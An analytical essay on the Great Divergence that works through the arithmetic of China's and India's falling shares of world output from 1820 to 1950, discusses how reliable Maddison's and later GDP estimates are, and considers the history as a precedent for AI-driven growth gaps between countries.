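# The Great Divergence as a Precedent for Losing Share Through Slower Growth

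## What the Great Divergence was and what it is said to show

The Great Divergence is the widening of the gap in output per person that separated north-western Europe and its overseas offshoots (above all the United States) from the rest of the world. Most of it happened in the nineteenth century. In 1800 almost every economy was still agrarian, and the gaps between large regions were small by modern standards, so a country's total output depended mainly on its population. China and India had the most people, and by the usual estimates they produced about half of world output between them in 1820.

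Britain was by then in the middle of its industrial revolution, the shift from muscle, wood and hand tools to machines, coal and steam. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed within decades. By 1900 these countries produced several times as much per person as China or India and made most of the world's manufactured goods. Britain ruled India, while China had lost a series of wars and treaties had taken away its right to set its own tariffs. Japan was the only independent Asian country well on the way to an industrial economy.

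This history is a possible precedent for AI because China and India lost share of world output even though their combined output did not collapse. Other countries' output grew faster, mostly by one or two percentage points a year, and over the 130 years to 1950 the two countries' share fell from about half to under a tenth. The argument is that a larger difference in growth rates could cause a similar fall much sooner.

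### Output, output per person and share

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and is a rough stand-in for average income. A country's world output share is its GDP divided by world GDP.

Comparing incomes across countries requires a common unit, and market exchange rates are a poor way to convert to one. WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy*, a data page from an Austrian research institute, explains that the same income in US dollars buys more in a country with lower prices. Economists therefore convert at purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. The resulting unit is the international dollar, which the World Bank's *What is an “international dollar”?* defines as the amount that buys in a given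 country about what one US dollar buys in the United States.

In a hypothetical world of two countries, Upland has 100 people and a GDP of $200,000, or $2,000 a person, and Lowland has 400 people and a GDP of 800,000 shillings. A dollar costs four shillings on the currency market, so Lowland's GDP is also $200,000, half of world output. But a basket of goods that costs $1 in Upland costs only two shillings in Lowland, so at purchasing power parity Lowland's GDP is 400,000 international dollars, or 1,000 a person. By this measure, Lowlanders are half as rich as Uplanders, but their country produces two thirds of world output.

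The Great Divergence concerns output per person, while arguments about lost share concern total output, and the two don't always change together. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, put Chinese GDP per person in 1700 at 55 percent of the level in the Netherlands, then the richest country in Europe. But China had 138 million people and the Netherlands 1.9 million, so China's economy was still about forty times as large.

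### Coal, colonies and the date of the gap

The American historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularized the name. In *The Great Divergence*, Pomeranz (2000) argued that as late as 1750 the most advanced parts of Europe and East Asia closely resembled each other in life expectancy, consumption, markets and household strategies. In the preface to the 2021 edition, he recalls that he had meant to write an introductory chapter on the advantages western Europe already had, but grew less and less convinced of them as he read.

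The choice of regions to compare mattered a great deal. Britain is small and China is closer in size to a continent, so Pomeranz compared Britain and the Netherlands with the Yangzi Delta, the rich commercial region around modern Shanghai. He asked why the delta did not become England, and also why England did not end up like the delta, which was prosperous and commercial, with extensive handicraft industry, but running short of land.

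He attributed the divergence to coal and colonies. Before fossil fuels, food, fuel, fibre and timber all competed for land, and growing populations at both ends of Eurasia were pressing against the limit of what it could supply. Coal eased part of this problem for Britain. Its output around 1820 gave as much energy each year as at least 15 million acres of managed woodland. Geography also helped, because British mines flooded and fuel at the pithead cost almost nothing, so even a very wasteful steam engine was worth using to pump out water. That made the engine worth improving until it was economical elsewhere. China's best coal lay hundreds of miles inland from the delta, and its largest mines had more trouble with ventilation than with water.

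The rest of the relief came from American cotton, sugar and timber, with slaves producing most of the cotton and sugar. Replacing American cotton with home-grown wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres, which exceeds all of Britain's pasture and cropland combined. The delta also had suppliers in the Chinese interior, but as populations there grew, those regions ate more of their own rice, wove more of their own cloth and had less to sell. Britain may not have been close to running out of wood, since charcoal prices there stayed fairly steady. Pomeranz claims only that Britain might have stagnated without coal and American imports.

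On the date he has given ground. Older accounts had Europe ahead of Asia by 1500 at the latest. Pomeranz and like-minded historians, many of them at Californian universities and hence known as the California School, moved the parting of the ways to about 1800. Economic historians have since reconstructed GDP for both continents from tax records, customs accounts, parish registers and Chinese local gazetteers, and they arrive at a date in between. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find the delta broadly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700. By the 1820s it stood at around 1,050 international dollars a person in 1990 prices, half the Dutch level. (On that scale 400 means that most people live at bare subsistence.)

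These estimates rest on assumptions. In 2021 Broadberry and colleagues had no direct series for the delta, so they assumed that some Chinese region had always led the Chinese average by 75 percent, as the delta did in the 1820s. A later reconstruction from local sources, the one Broadberry and Zhai prefer, gives broadly similar results, which makes the 1700 date more secure. Parity in 1800 is also hard to reconcile with a twofold gap in the 1820s.

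In the 2021 preface to *The Great Divergence*, Pomeranz provisionally accepts the new figures. They imply that the split came earlier than he had suggested, though not dramatically so, and that falling incomes in China, where population was booming, contributed more to it than growth in Europe did. He then separates two questions that the phrase "great divergence" combines. One is when Europe's richest regions overtook China's in income per person. The other, which he thinks is probably more important, is when any part of the world moved from slow, episodic growth to sustained growth. He notes that Dutch income per person in the first years of the nineteenth century was only 5 percent above its peaks in the 1590s and 1640s.

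Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, concentrates on sustained growth and still defends a date of 1800. In his view, income per person in north-western Europe before then rose in short bursts separated by long flat periods, and never got much beyond the earlier peaks of Italy and China. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, replied before Goldstone's article appeared in print. British GDP per person grew by 0.19 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and 0.44 percent in the second, even as population growth accelerated, which in most pre-industrial economies would have cancelled out the gain. This was a real change, but a very slow one. At 0.44 percent a year, income takes nearly 160 years to double, so Goldstone's reluctance to call it a breakthrough is understandable.

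One of Goldstone's arguments works against his own case, though. He holds that the standard estimates exaggerate British growth in the eighteenth century. But as Broadberry points out, historians compare British and Chinese incomes in 1840 and work backwards, so slower growth before then implies a richer Britain in 1700 and an earlier divergence.

This dispute over dating matters less for China's share of world output than for its living standards. Chinese income per person fell in the eighteenth century, but the population grew fast enough that total output rose. A country in that position can fall behind in living standards while keeping its share of the world economy. The large loss of share came after 1820, when all sides agree that growth in the West was sustained.

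### Four claims in a chain

To treat this history as a warning about AI, one needs four separate claims to hold.

1. A modest growth gap, if it lasts, shifts shares a long way. Let Upland's output grow at 2 percent a year while Lowland's stands still, and in 35 years Lowland drops from two thirds of world output to half, with nobody there producing any less. The claim fails if the gap closes early, for instance because followers copy the leader's methods.
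2. Lost share means lost power. This fails if power rests on something other than total output, such as output per person, industry or a state's ability to tax. China lost its first war with Britain in 1842, when its economy was still several times the larger of the two.
3. Lost power harms those who lose it. This fails if a country can decline in relative terms behind secure borders and go on getting richer.
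4. Faster growth compresses the process. This fails if everyone speeds up together, because shares respond to the gap between growth rates. A leader growing at 30 percent a year pulls away from a follower growing at 28 percent no faster than a leader at 3 percent pulls away from a follower at 1 percent.

Support for one claim does not carry over to the others. Someone can accept every figure on China's falling share and still think that gunboats or bad government did the damage, and that the falling share was a symptom.

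### Who invokes the precedent

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president on economic policy, asks whether AI will lead to a “second Great Divergence”. The Council covers the history in two sentences and a footnote to Pomeranz, saying that most economies once grew at a similarly slow rate until the Industrial Revolution sent the industrializing ones ahead. The paper gives no figures for China's or India's share in the nineteenth century and no account of what happened to the countries that fell behind. The term had already been applied to AI in a 2022 study by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, “Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?”, which the Council lists in its table of forecasts.

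Most of the paper compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption. The United States ranks first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI exceeded $470 billion in the United States and was roughly $50 billion in the EU. A lead in investment could open a growth gap, but the Council of Economic Advisers does not estimate its size or duration, and some of its own numbers suggest quick imitation. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with a model among the world's top 200, trailed the American frontier by 11 months, a much shorter lag than China's behind Britain in steam.

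The Council also leaves artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the intellectual work humans can, out of its analysis. Yet it grants that AI able to perform every human task would bring “absolutely explosive growth”, and the claim about compression would matter most in that case. The paper argues for the Trump administration's AI policies. It treats American “dominance” as the goal but gives no argument that a larger economy leads to power over others.

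The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. This means the EU's economy grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the world's, a gap similar in size to those of the nineteenth century. The Council attributes the fall to fast growth in emerging markets and slow growth in Germany and many other EU countries, which lagged even other rich economies. Yet no foreign power took over Europe's courts or tariffs in those years, and Europeans became richer. Harm may still come, but so far the EU has lost a large share of world GDP without the subordination that China and India suffered.

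The same process can occur among people instead of countries, even if every AI system does what its owner wants and none steals, deceives or seizes power. Some owners will spend part of what their capital earns on houses, travel, their children or other people. Others will reinvest nearly all of it in more chips, power plants and machines. If both groups earn the same return, the reinvesting owners' wealth grows faster. Given enough time, the consuming owners' share of the total shrinks towards nothing, though they may be growing richer every year.

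Whether that would hurt them depends on the same intermediate steps as before. An owner with a tiny share of a vast economy can live very well if courts keep enforcing property rights regardless of who is richest, and if what the owner wants does not go to the highest bidder. But land does go to the highest bidder, and political influence does too in many places.

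## How a growth gap became a lost share, 1820 to 1950

The rule behind Lowland's loss of share to Upland in the two-country example uses only school algebra, and it also closely describes China's decline.

### The arithmetic of shares

Let Y be a country's GDP, W the world's GDP and s the country's share, so that s = Y/W. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, ln s = ln Y − ln W. The logarithm of any quantity changes at that quantity's growth rate, so

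growth rate of s = g − g_W

where g is the growth rate of the country's output and g_W that of the world's. Suppose a country grows by 1 percent in a year when the world grows by 3. Its share becomes 1.01/1.03 of what it was, which is about 2 percent smaller. That means 2 percent of the share and not two percentage points: a country with a tenth of world output drops to 9.8 percent. (The subtraction is exact for continuously compounded rates. At growth of 1 or 2 percent a year, these differ from ordinary annual rates by a hundredth or two of a percentage point.)

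If the world's growth rate exceeds a country's by a constant gap d, the country's share after t years is its starting value times e^(−dt). The share halves in ln 2/d years, or about 69 divided by the gap in percentage points. A gap of one point halves a share in about 69 years, 1.5 points in 46 years and two points in 35.

But the world includes the country, so a large country that grows slowly lowers the world average. When Upland outgrew Lowland by two points a year for 35 years, Lowland's share fell by only a quarter, from 67 percent to 50. Its odds, s/(1 − s), which are its output divided by everyone else's, halved from 2 to 1. The odds change at g − g_R, the country's growth rate minus that of the rest of the world. If the gap stayed the same, the odds would keep halving every 35 years, to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and Lowland's share would fall to 33, 20 and 11 percent. So a large share shrinks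 slowly at first, relative to its size, and later almost halves each time the odds do.

World growth is a weighted average, g_W = s·g + (1 − s)·g_R, where s is a country's share of world output, g is its growth rate, and g_R is the growth rate of the rest of the world, so g − g_W = (1 − s)(g − g_R). If a country produces a third of world output, a gap of 1.8 points against the rest of the world is only 1.2 points against the whole world. If it produces a twentieth, the two gaps are nearly equal.

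### China's three halvings

The usual source for shares this far back is Angus Maddison, a British economist who spent decades assembling GDP estimates for the whole world. These percentages of world GDP are based on the output figures in his *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), which are in 1990 international dollars, and the early percentages are rough.

| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
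|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Western Europe | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| of which Britain | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 27.3 |

China's output rose from $229 billion in 1820 to $245 billion in 1950, an increase of 7 percent, or 0.05 percent a year. World output rose from $695 billion to $5,332 billion, or 1.57 percent a year. At that average gap of 1.5 percentage points, a share of world output halves about every 46 years. Over 130 years, that amounts to 2.8 halvings, which reduced China's share by a factor of 7.2, from 32.9 percent to 4.6 percent.

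The rest of the world grew by 1.84 percent a year, 1.8 points faster than China. China produced 49 cents' worth of goods and services in 1820 for every dollar's worth that other countries produced, but 5 cents' worth in 1950.

The same calculation for each sub-period gives the following, with growth in percent a year and gaps in percentage points (rounding accounts for differences of a hundredth):

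| | China's growth | World growth | Gap with the world | Gap with the rest of the world | Halving time of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | −0.37 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.74 | 53 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.56 | 2.09 | 1.53 | 1.75 | 45 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.04 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 39 years |
| 1820–1950 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 46 years |

Between 1820 and 1913, the gap between China's growth rate and that of the rest of the world hardly changed. A constant gap of 1.79 percentage points a year from 1820 would have left China with 16.7 percent of world output in 1870 and 8.5 percent in 1913, within half a point of Maddison's figures. China's relative decline appears to speed up when its growth is compared with the world average, mostly because that average includes China, whose weight in it fell from a third in 1820 to less than a tenth by 1913.

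The causes behind that steady number changed over time. Between 1820 and 1870, China's output fell by 17 percent, while the world's grew slowly by later standards. The period from 1870 to 1913 is the purest case of losing share through slower growth. China had its best growth of the 130 years, but its share still halved because world growth had more than doubled.

China's near-zero average growth after 1913 combines a rise and a fall. *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run* (Maddison, 1998) estimates that income per person grew by about 7 percent between 1890 and 1933. Eight years of war with Japan and more than three of civil war then brought it back to its 1890 level by 1952. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison, 2003) puts China's output in 1950 at $240 billion, slightly lower than the 2007 book does. With that figure, growth since 1913 is barely negative instead of barely positive,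 and China's 1950 share is 4.5 percent instead of 4.6.

The choice of 1820 as a starting point matters more, because China's share of world output was then at a peak. The share was about 25 percent in 1500, 29 percent in 1600 and 22 percent in 1700. By 1950 it had fallen by a factor of seven from its 1820 level, but by a factor of nearly five from its 1700 level.

### What the Taiping war did

China's output fell in absolute terms between 1820 and 1870, a period that included one of the deadliest wars in history, the Taiping rebellion. It began in 1850 in the southern province of Guangxi, led by Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. The rebels marched north, took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years. The fighting reached 16 provinces, including the richest. The regular imperial troops could not stop the rebels, and the dynasty survived because provincial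 officials raised and trained new armies.

Maddison gives the usual estimate that the war directly killed 20 million people. Lower birth rates and higher mortality added to the loss. The five provinces that suffered most had 154 million people in 1819 and 102 million in 1893. The state, short of money, also neglected its dikes. In the 1850s the Yellow River burst its banks, devastated parts of the same region, and took a new course that reached the sea more than 400 kilometres north of the old one. Three northern provinces lost another 14 million people to Muslim revolts, the brutal repression that followed, and a famine in 1877–78.

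China's population kept growing until about 1850, when it passed 400 million. By 1870 it had fallen to 358 million, 6 percent below its 1820 level. The rest of the fall in output comes from income per person, which drops from 600 dollars to 530 in Maddison's series. That drop is partly an assumption. Maddison thought it clear that living standards fell in the war zones during the fighting, and he assumed they had not fully recovered by 1890.

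Farm records give some independent support. Provincial officials reported to the court twice a year on the quality of the harvest, scoring a bumper crop at 100 and a normal one at about 75. Ma and de Jong (2016), in *Unfolding the Turbulent Century*, used these scores to estimate yields between 1840 and 1912, assuming that farming methods hardly changed. They find that output per unit of land declined through the 1850s and 1860s, and they suspect both a worsening climate and shocks such as the Taiping war. The scores can't separate the two causes. There were also fewer people per field after the war, so lower yields need not have meant less food for each survivor. But China's share of world output depends on its total output, and with the cultivated area roughly constant, lower yields point to a smaller total.

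These disasters may account for about seven of the 16 points of share that China lost between 1820 and 1870. The provinces that escaped the rebellions grew in population by 0.46 percent a year between 1819 and 1893. If all of China had done the same, with income per person staying at $600 and the rest of the world growing as it did, China's output in 1870 would have been about $288 billion instead of $190 billion, and its share 24 percent instead of 17. China would still have lost about nine points. The estimate is crude, since some of the growth in the peaceful provinces may have come from refugees, and more people on the same land might have pushed incomes down.

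By 1950 the difference would have been smaller still. If the larger China of 1870 had then grown at the real China's rates, it would have produced 6.8 percent of world output in 1950 instead of 4.6 percent. Unlike a war, which lowers the level of output once, a growth gap keeps shrinking a country's share for as long as it lasts.

The war had foreign as well as domestic causes. According to Maddison, China's defeat by Britain in 1842 had weakened imperial authority in Guangxi, where the rebellion started. To that extent, lost power led to lost output, the reverse of the order assumed in the warning about AI.

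### India, with the border corrected

In Maddison's estimates, India's output never fell from one benchmark date to the next. It rose from $111 billion in 1820 to $204 billion in 1913, or 0.65 percent a year. World output grew by 1.47 percent a year, which was 0.8 points faster than India's (0.9 points if India is excluded from the world total). At that rate India's share of world output would halve in 84 years, so it more than halved over these 93 years even though India's output nearly doubled.

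India's growth gap was less steady than China's. From 1820 to 1870 India grew by 0.38 percent a year, 0.56 points less than the world, a gap that would halve its share in 124 years. From 1870 to 1913 its growth more than doubled, to 0.96 percent, but the gap with the world also doubled, to 1.13 points, which cut the halving time to 61 years. (Against the rest of the world, the two gaps were 0.65 and 1.25 points.)

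India's 1950 figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it excludes Pakistan, which then included what is now Bangladesh, while the figures up to 1913 cover the undivided country. Without adjustment, the figures imply that India's output grew by 0.23 percent a year after 1913, 1.6 points slower than the world's. About 80 million people lived in Pakistan in 1950. If they produced as much per person as Indians did, $619, including them would add about $50 billion. The undivided territory's share of world output in 1950 would then be just over 5 percent, not 4.2. Its output would have grown by about 0.8 percent a year, about one point slower than the world's, which is a slightly smaller gap than before 1913. On this estimate, the change of border accounts for a third of India's apparent gap after 1913.

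India had already lost a third of its share of world output between 1700 and 1820, falling from 24.4 percent to 16.0 percent while its output grew by 0.17 percent a year. Britain's industrialization can't explain much of that decline. China gained the most share over the same period, more than ten percentage points.

### People and output per person

A country's share of world output is its share of world population multiplied by its output per person relative to the world average. Maddison's 2003 tables supply the population figures, and for China the two factors are:

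| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population, percent | 22.9 | 36.6 | 28.1 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| GDP per person, percent of the world average | 97 | 90 | 61 | 36 | 21 |

China's rise before 1820 came entirely from population growth. Its population grew from 138 to 381 million, nearly twice as fast as Europe's by Maddison's estimate, while income per person stayed at 600 dollars and fell slightly relative to the rest of the world. Some of this growth was recovery, since the population had been 160 million in 1600. The constant 600 dollars is doubtful, and if income per person fell, as Broadberry and colleagues estimate, population growth had to make up for that decline too.

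After 1820 China's population and output per person both grew more slowly than the world's, but the difference in output per person mattered more. China's population grew by 0.28 percent a year and the world's by 0.68 percent, which accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.5-point gap in annual growth. The other 1.1 points, nearly three quarters of the gap, came from output per person. China's fell by a quarter, from 600 dollars to 448, or 0.22 percent a year, while the world average grew by 0.89 percent a year. Four fifths of the 1.1 points therefore came from growth elsewhere, and the rest from China getting poorer.

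Population mattered most from 1820 to 1870, when China's falling share of world population accounted for 40 percent of its loss of output share. By 1913–1950 it accounted for under 20 percent. If China had kept its 1820 share of world population but its relative income had still fallen as it did, it would have produced under 8 percent of world output in 1950.

The split is similar for India between 1820 and 1913, with about a fifth of the lost share coming from slower population growth and the rest from output per person. But Indian output per person rose from 533 dollars to 673 over that period, while the world average more than doubled. After 1913, the share of world population living in the territory of undivided India rose slightly, so all of the remaining loss came from output per person.

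### Who gained

Shares must add up to 100 percent, so other countries gained every percentage point that China and India lost. This does not mean that the gainers took that output from China and India. World GDP was nearly eight times as large in 1950 as in 1820, and most of what the gainers produced in 1950 had been added to world output since 1820.

Western Europe gained the most up to 1870. Its share of world output rose by ten percentage points, and Britain accounted for nearly four of them. The United States gained seven. Among the dates compared, Britain's share peaked at about 9 percent, which is less than one might expect of the first industrial nation and below the 12 percent that India, then under British rule, still had.

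From 1870 to 1913 Western Europe gained nothing at all. Its economy grew by 2.1 percent a year, a rate that would have raised its share quickly in the first half of the century, but the world was now growing at 2.1 percent too. China and India lost another 13 points between them and the United States gained ten. American output overtook China's in the course of this period. The ratio between two economies changes at the difference between their growth rates, just as a share does. In 1870 the American economy was 52 percent of the size of China's, and it then grew 3.3 points a year faster, enough to close the distance in 20 years. That gives 1890, and Maddison dates the American lead to the 1890s. (Japan, with about 3 percent of world output in both 1820 and 1950, barely figures in this accounting.)

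From 1820 to 1950, China and India together lost 40 percentage points. The United States gained 25.5 and Western Europe only three. Most of the remainder went to Latin America, the lands that became the Soviet Union, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The American share of world output rose more because of population growth than because of rising income per person. By Maddison's 2003 figures, the population of the United States grew fifteenfold between 1820 and 1950, from 10 million to 152 million, while output per person rose between seven- and eightfold. When both are measured relative to world growth, population accounts for about two thirds of the increase in the American share. Much of the shift in world output away from Asia therefore came from population growth in the United States, and industrial technology alone would have caused a much smaller shift.

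Western Europe also lost share after 1913. Through two world wars and a depression, its output grew by 1.2 percent a year, 0.6 points less than the world's, and its share of world output fell from 33 percent to 26 percent. In percentage points, that was a bigger loss than China's in the same years. Output per person in Western Europe still rose by about a third.

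## How far the output estimates can be trusted

Nobody measured China's output in 1820, so Maddison estimated it by multiplying a population of 381 million by an income of 600 international dollars a person. The result is $229 billion, which gives China 33 percent of the world economy. Other scholars broadly agree with the population estimate, but Maddison assumed the income figure.

### Where the 600 dollars come from

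Deng and O'Brien (2016) explain in *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times* that Maddison worked towards the nineteenth century from both earlier and later dates. Working back from the later date, he started with China's GDP in 1990, the benchmark year, and converted it into international dollars using a comparison of that year's prices. This comparison fixes how rich China was relative to other countries in 1990, and he used growth rates to calculate earlier levels from it. If income per person was $1,871 in 1990 and had grown 3.2-fold since 1933, it must have been about $579 in 1933. Maddison used growth rates for the main sectors of the economy to work back to 1913, and an assumed growth rate to work back to 1870.

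Maddison assumed that the Chinese of the year 1 lived on $450 a year, close to the World Bank's modern poverty line of about a dollar a day. He also assumed that income rose by a third under the Song dynasty, which ended in 1279, and stayed at $600 until about 1850. The 1820 figure comes from this projection, so it depends on the claim that income per person hardly changed for more than five centuries.

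Maddison's main support for that claim was the work of Dwight Perkins, an American economist who in 1969 published estimates of Chinese grain output since the fourteenth century. But Perkins got his preferred totals by multiplying the population by a constant 286 kilograms of unhusked rice per person. Because he assumed constant output per person, his totals can't count as evidence for it. Perkins also tried multiplying cultivated land by yields, which according to Deng and O’Brien gives between 2,635 and 5,124 kilocalories per person per day, while the constant implies just under 2,000.

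The population figure is firmer. Published estimates for 1820 run from 361 to 383 million, a spread of 6 percent. Historians produce them by multiplying the number of male taxpayers Chinese officials registered by an assumed family size, so they aren't census results. The evidence for other countries can be much worse. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, warns that most national figures for years before 1500, and many later ones, are little more than guesses.

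### Missing records and modern prices

Deng and O'Brien doubt that better research can repair the Chinese series, because the imperial state never collected the necessary data. It carried out no empire-wide land survey after 1690. The unit of area, the mu, varied more than fourfold from place to place, and officials counted several mu of poor land as one for tax purposes. *Chinese National Income, ca. 1661–1933* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2015) lists modern estimates of the cultivated area in 1812 that range from 789 million to 1,177 million mu. Farming was about two thirds of the economy, so the uncertainty about total output is also large.

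The other problem is that using the 1990 benchmark for 1820 assumes the purchasing power of Chinese money relative to other currencies stayed the same for 170 years. Even recent price surveys give very different results. The 2005 survey cut estimates of Chinese and Indian GDP per person by more than 40 percent, and the 2011 survey raised them again.

Deng and O'Brien converted Maddison's incomes into calories, using 1990 prices for Chinese rice and European wheat, to show how much the comparison depends on the unit. This reversed the ranking, putting Chinese living standards above Europe's for six or seven centuries, until the mid-nineteenth. They call rice an "equally implausible" unit and don't offer the result as a rival estimate. Their calculation also contains a slip, since the rice series falls by 23 percent between 1850 and 1860 while the dollar series behind it falls by 12 percent.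 With a constant rice price, both should fall by the same percentage.

Prices from the period give a better test. Broadberry and colleagues collected British and Chinese prices of seven goods around 1840, when output per person was £27.07 in Britain and 13.05 taels (a weight of silver) in China. Measured by how much rice it would buy in each country, Chinese output per person was 86 percent of the British level. Measured in wheat it was 37 percent, in cotton cloth 26 percent and in iron under 5 percent. The rice comparison favours China because rice was an expensive import in Britain, while iron, priced in silver, cost about three times as much in China as in Britain. A weighted basket of all seven goods gives 24 percent. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which good is used, but Britain is ahead on all seven.

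The economic historian Gregory Clark calls all of Maddison's numbers for years before 1820 "fictions" in *A. Maddison*, a review of *Contours of the World Economy*. He mainly criticizes the assumption that bare subsistence cost $400 a year. At 1990 American prices, that bought about three quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. Anthropologists have recorded a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day among modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators, much of it from meat, so Clark values their income at at least twice Maddison's minimum.

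The low minimum matters because Maddison put nearly every society close to it in the year 1000, which guaranteed growth between then and 1820. Clark points out that with a minimum of $700, the world would show no growth from the year 1 to 1820. Some of the European figures look just as mechanical, with Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all growing at exactly 0.170 percent a year per person from 1500 to 1820.

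Most of this concerns centuries well before Asia lost share. But if even hunter-gatherers lived on $800 a year, then Maddison's 1820 figures of $600 for China and $533 for India are too low. Correcting them would raise Asia's share in 1820 and make its later fall steeper.

### Estimates built from land and harvests

Broadberry and colleagues replaced the assumed $600 with a series calculated from production. They multiplied cultivated land by crop yields for each decade, then added industry and services, using indicators such as salt output and the pay of soldiers and officials. They estimate that Chinese income per person was $1,103 in 1700, $727 in 1750, $614 in 1800 and $599 in 1840. Income fell because the population grew faster than the area of farmland. Grain yields rose by less than a quarter between 1685 and 1850, too little to make up for the loss of farmland per person.

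The 1840 level of Chinese income comes from the price comparison with Britain, which puts it at 24 percent of a British income of $2,521, or $599. This is almost exactly what Maddison had assumed. The match is somewhat reassuring because the ratio between the two countries comes from 1840 prices rather than 1990 prices. However, the comparison uses only seven goods and excludes rents and services. The method also assumes that Chinese textile output, the largest part of industry, grew in line with population.

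Broadberry and colleagues grade their figures for GDP per person under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) as accurate to within 5 percent. That looks optimistic, since they also report an alternative estimate for 1850 of $472, a fifth below their own, which other researchers reached by projecting backwards from 1933.

Xu and colleagues find a similar decline, from $852 in 1661 to $565 in 1812 and $538 in 1850. The two series share their main source for two thirds of the economy, because Zhihong Shi, a co-author of the second, also supplied the Qing land and yield figures for the first. The teams are therefore less independent than Bolt and van Zanden, the economic historians who update Maddison's dataset, suggest when they find the agreement reassuring.

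Xu and colleagues also checked their output estimates against different evidence, from the demand side. They estimated how much food people would have bought given wages and prices in Beijing from 1738, and used the size of the urban population to approximate the rest of the economy. The result broadly matches their output series, with the largest discrepancy in 1812, but it relies on wages from a single city.

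The two teams disagree more about the level of Chinese income in earlier years. For around 1700, Xu and colleagues estimate roughly $800, while Broadberry and colleagues estimate nearly 40 percent more. By the early nineteenth century, the difference is under 10 percent.

*India and the great divergence*, by Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, builds a similar series for India from output. Indian GDP per person was over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 and under 15 percent in 1871. Indian GDP per person itself declined steadily in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then levelled off. It fell from $682 in 1600 to $556 in 1850, while the British figure rose from $1,123 to $2,997. About five sixths of India's relative decline over those 250 years therefore came from British growth, and the rest from Indians getting poorer.

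Deng and O'Brien think such reconstructions further process the same poor records. Broadberry and colleagues reply that written descriptions of the Chinese economy also come from patchy and unrepresentative sources, so relying on them instead of the numbers does not avoid the problem. They add that scholars agree China was poor by the early nineteenth century. Anyone who rejects the eighteenth-century decline must therefore accept that China had been poor all along.

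### Which year's prices fit the past best

In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden tested how much the use of modern prices distorts estimates of past GDP. They collected direct comparisons of GDP per person between countries for particular years before 1940, such as those between Germany, Britain and the United States in 1913, and checked how closely backward projections matched them. One projection started from 1990 prices and one from 2011 prices. Another used the method of the Penn World Tables, a widely used international dataset. That method draws on all the price surveys since 1950 and projects backwards from the earliest.

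The 1990 benchmark fitted best, accounting for 65 percent of the variation in the historical ratios (an R² of 0.65), while the other two each accounted for about 57 percent. The 2011 survey was more accurate than the 1990 one, but relative prices had moved further from their historical levels by then. Applying the dataset's growth rates to the 2011 survey would make Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, probably because oil was so expensive in 2011. The Penn method puts Peru below subsistence for much of the nineteenth century, even though Peru's growth series is among the best available.

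This justifies preferring 1990 prices, but they still leave a third of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be error in the historical comparisons. The comparisons also don't go back beyond the nineteenth century, so they can't be used to test the estimates for 1700.

Bolt and van Zanden also grade the data for each region from 1 (high quality) to 4 (low). For 1820, Western Europe, East Asia, and the group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand get a 3, for historical research based on indirect data. The other five regions, including South and Southeast Asia, get a 4, for estimates based on assorted proxies. So India's share in 1820 has weaker support than China's. Western Europe reaches grade 2 by 1870, and every region has grade 1 by 1950.

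Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, describe the 2023 edition of the dataset. They keep the 1990 benchmark for earlier history and use 2011 prices only for the years after 1990. They also correct the comparison between Britain and the United States, which moves the date when the two countries reach equal income per person from the early twentieth century to 1880. For China since 1950, they use lower growth rates than the official ones, which raises the estimate of how rich China was in the 1950s.

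The largest change is in the amount of early data. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which reproduces the database's documentation, Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for years before 1820, and the new one has nearly 2,800. Many of the additions are annual values inferred from wages and town populations, so the underlying evidence has grown less than the number of observations. Even large bureaucratic states such as China rarely collected the data needed to estimate output, according to the documentation.

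### China's share in 1820, recomputed

The table below recalculates China's share using different figures for its population and income, while keeping the rest of the world's output at Maddison's $466 billion. The low income is the $472 alternative for 1850, and the high income is $800, twice Maddison's subsistence level, based on Clark's criticism. The row for Xu and colleagues interpolates between their figures for 1812 and 1850. The last column gives the halving time of China's share if it then fell to Maddison's 4.6 percent in 1950.

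| | People, millions | Income per person, dollars | Share of world output in 1820, percent | Halving time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | 381 | 600 | 32.9 | 46 |
| Lowest population | 361 | 600 | 31.7 | 47 |
| Highest population | 383 | 600 | 33.0 | 46 |
| Xu and colleagues | 382 | 559 | 31.4 | 47 |
| Lowest population and income | 361 | 472 | 26.8 | 51 |
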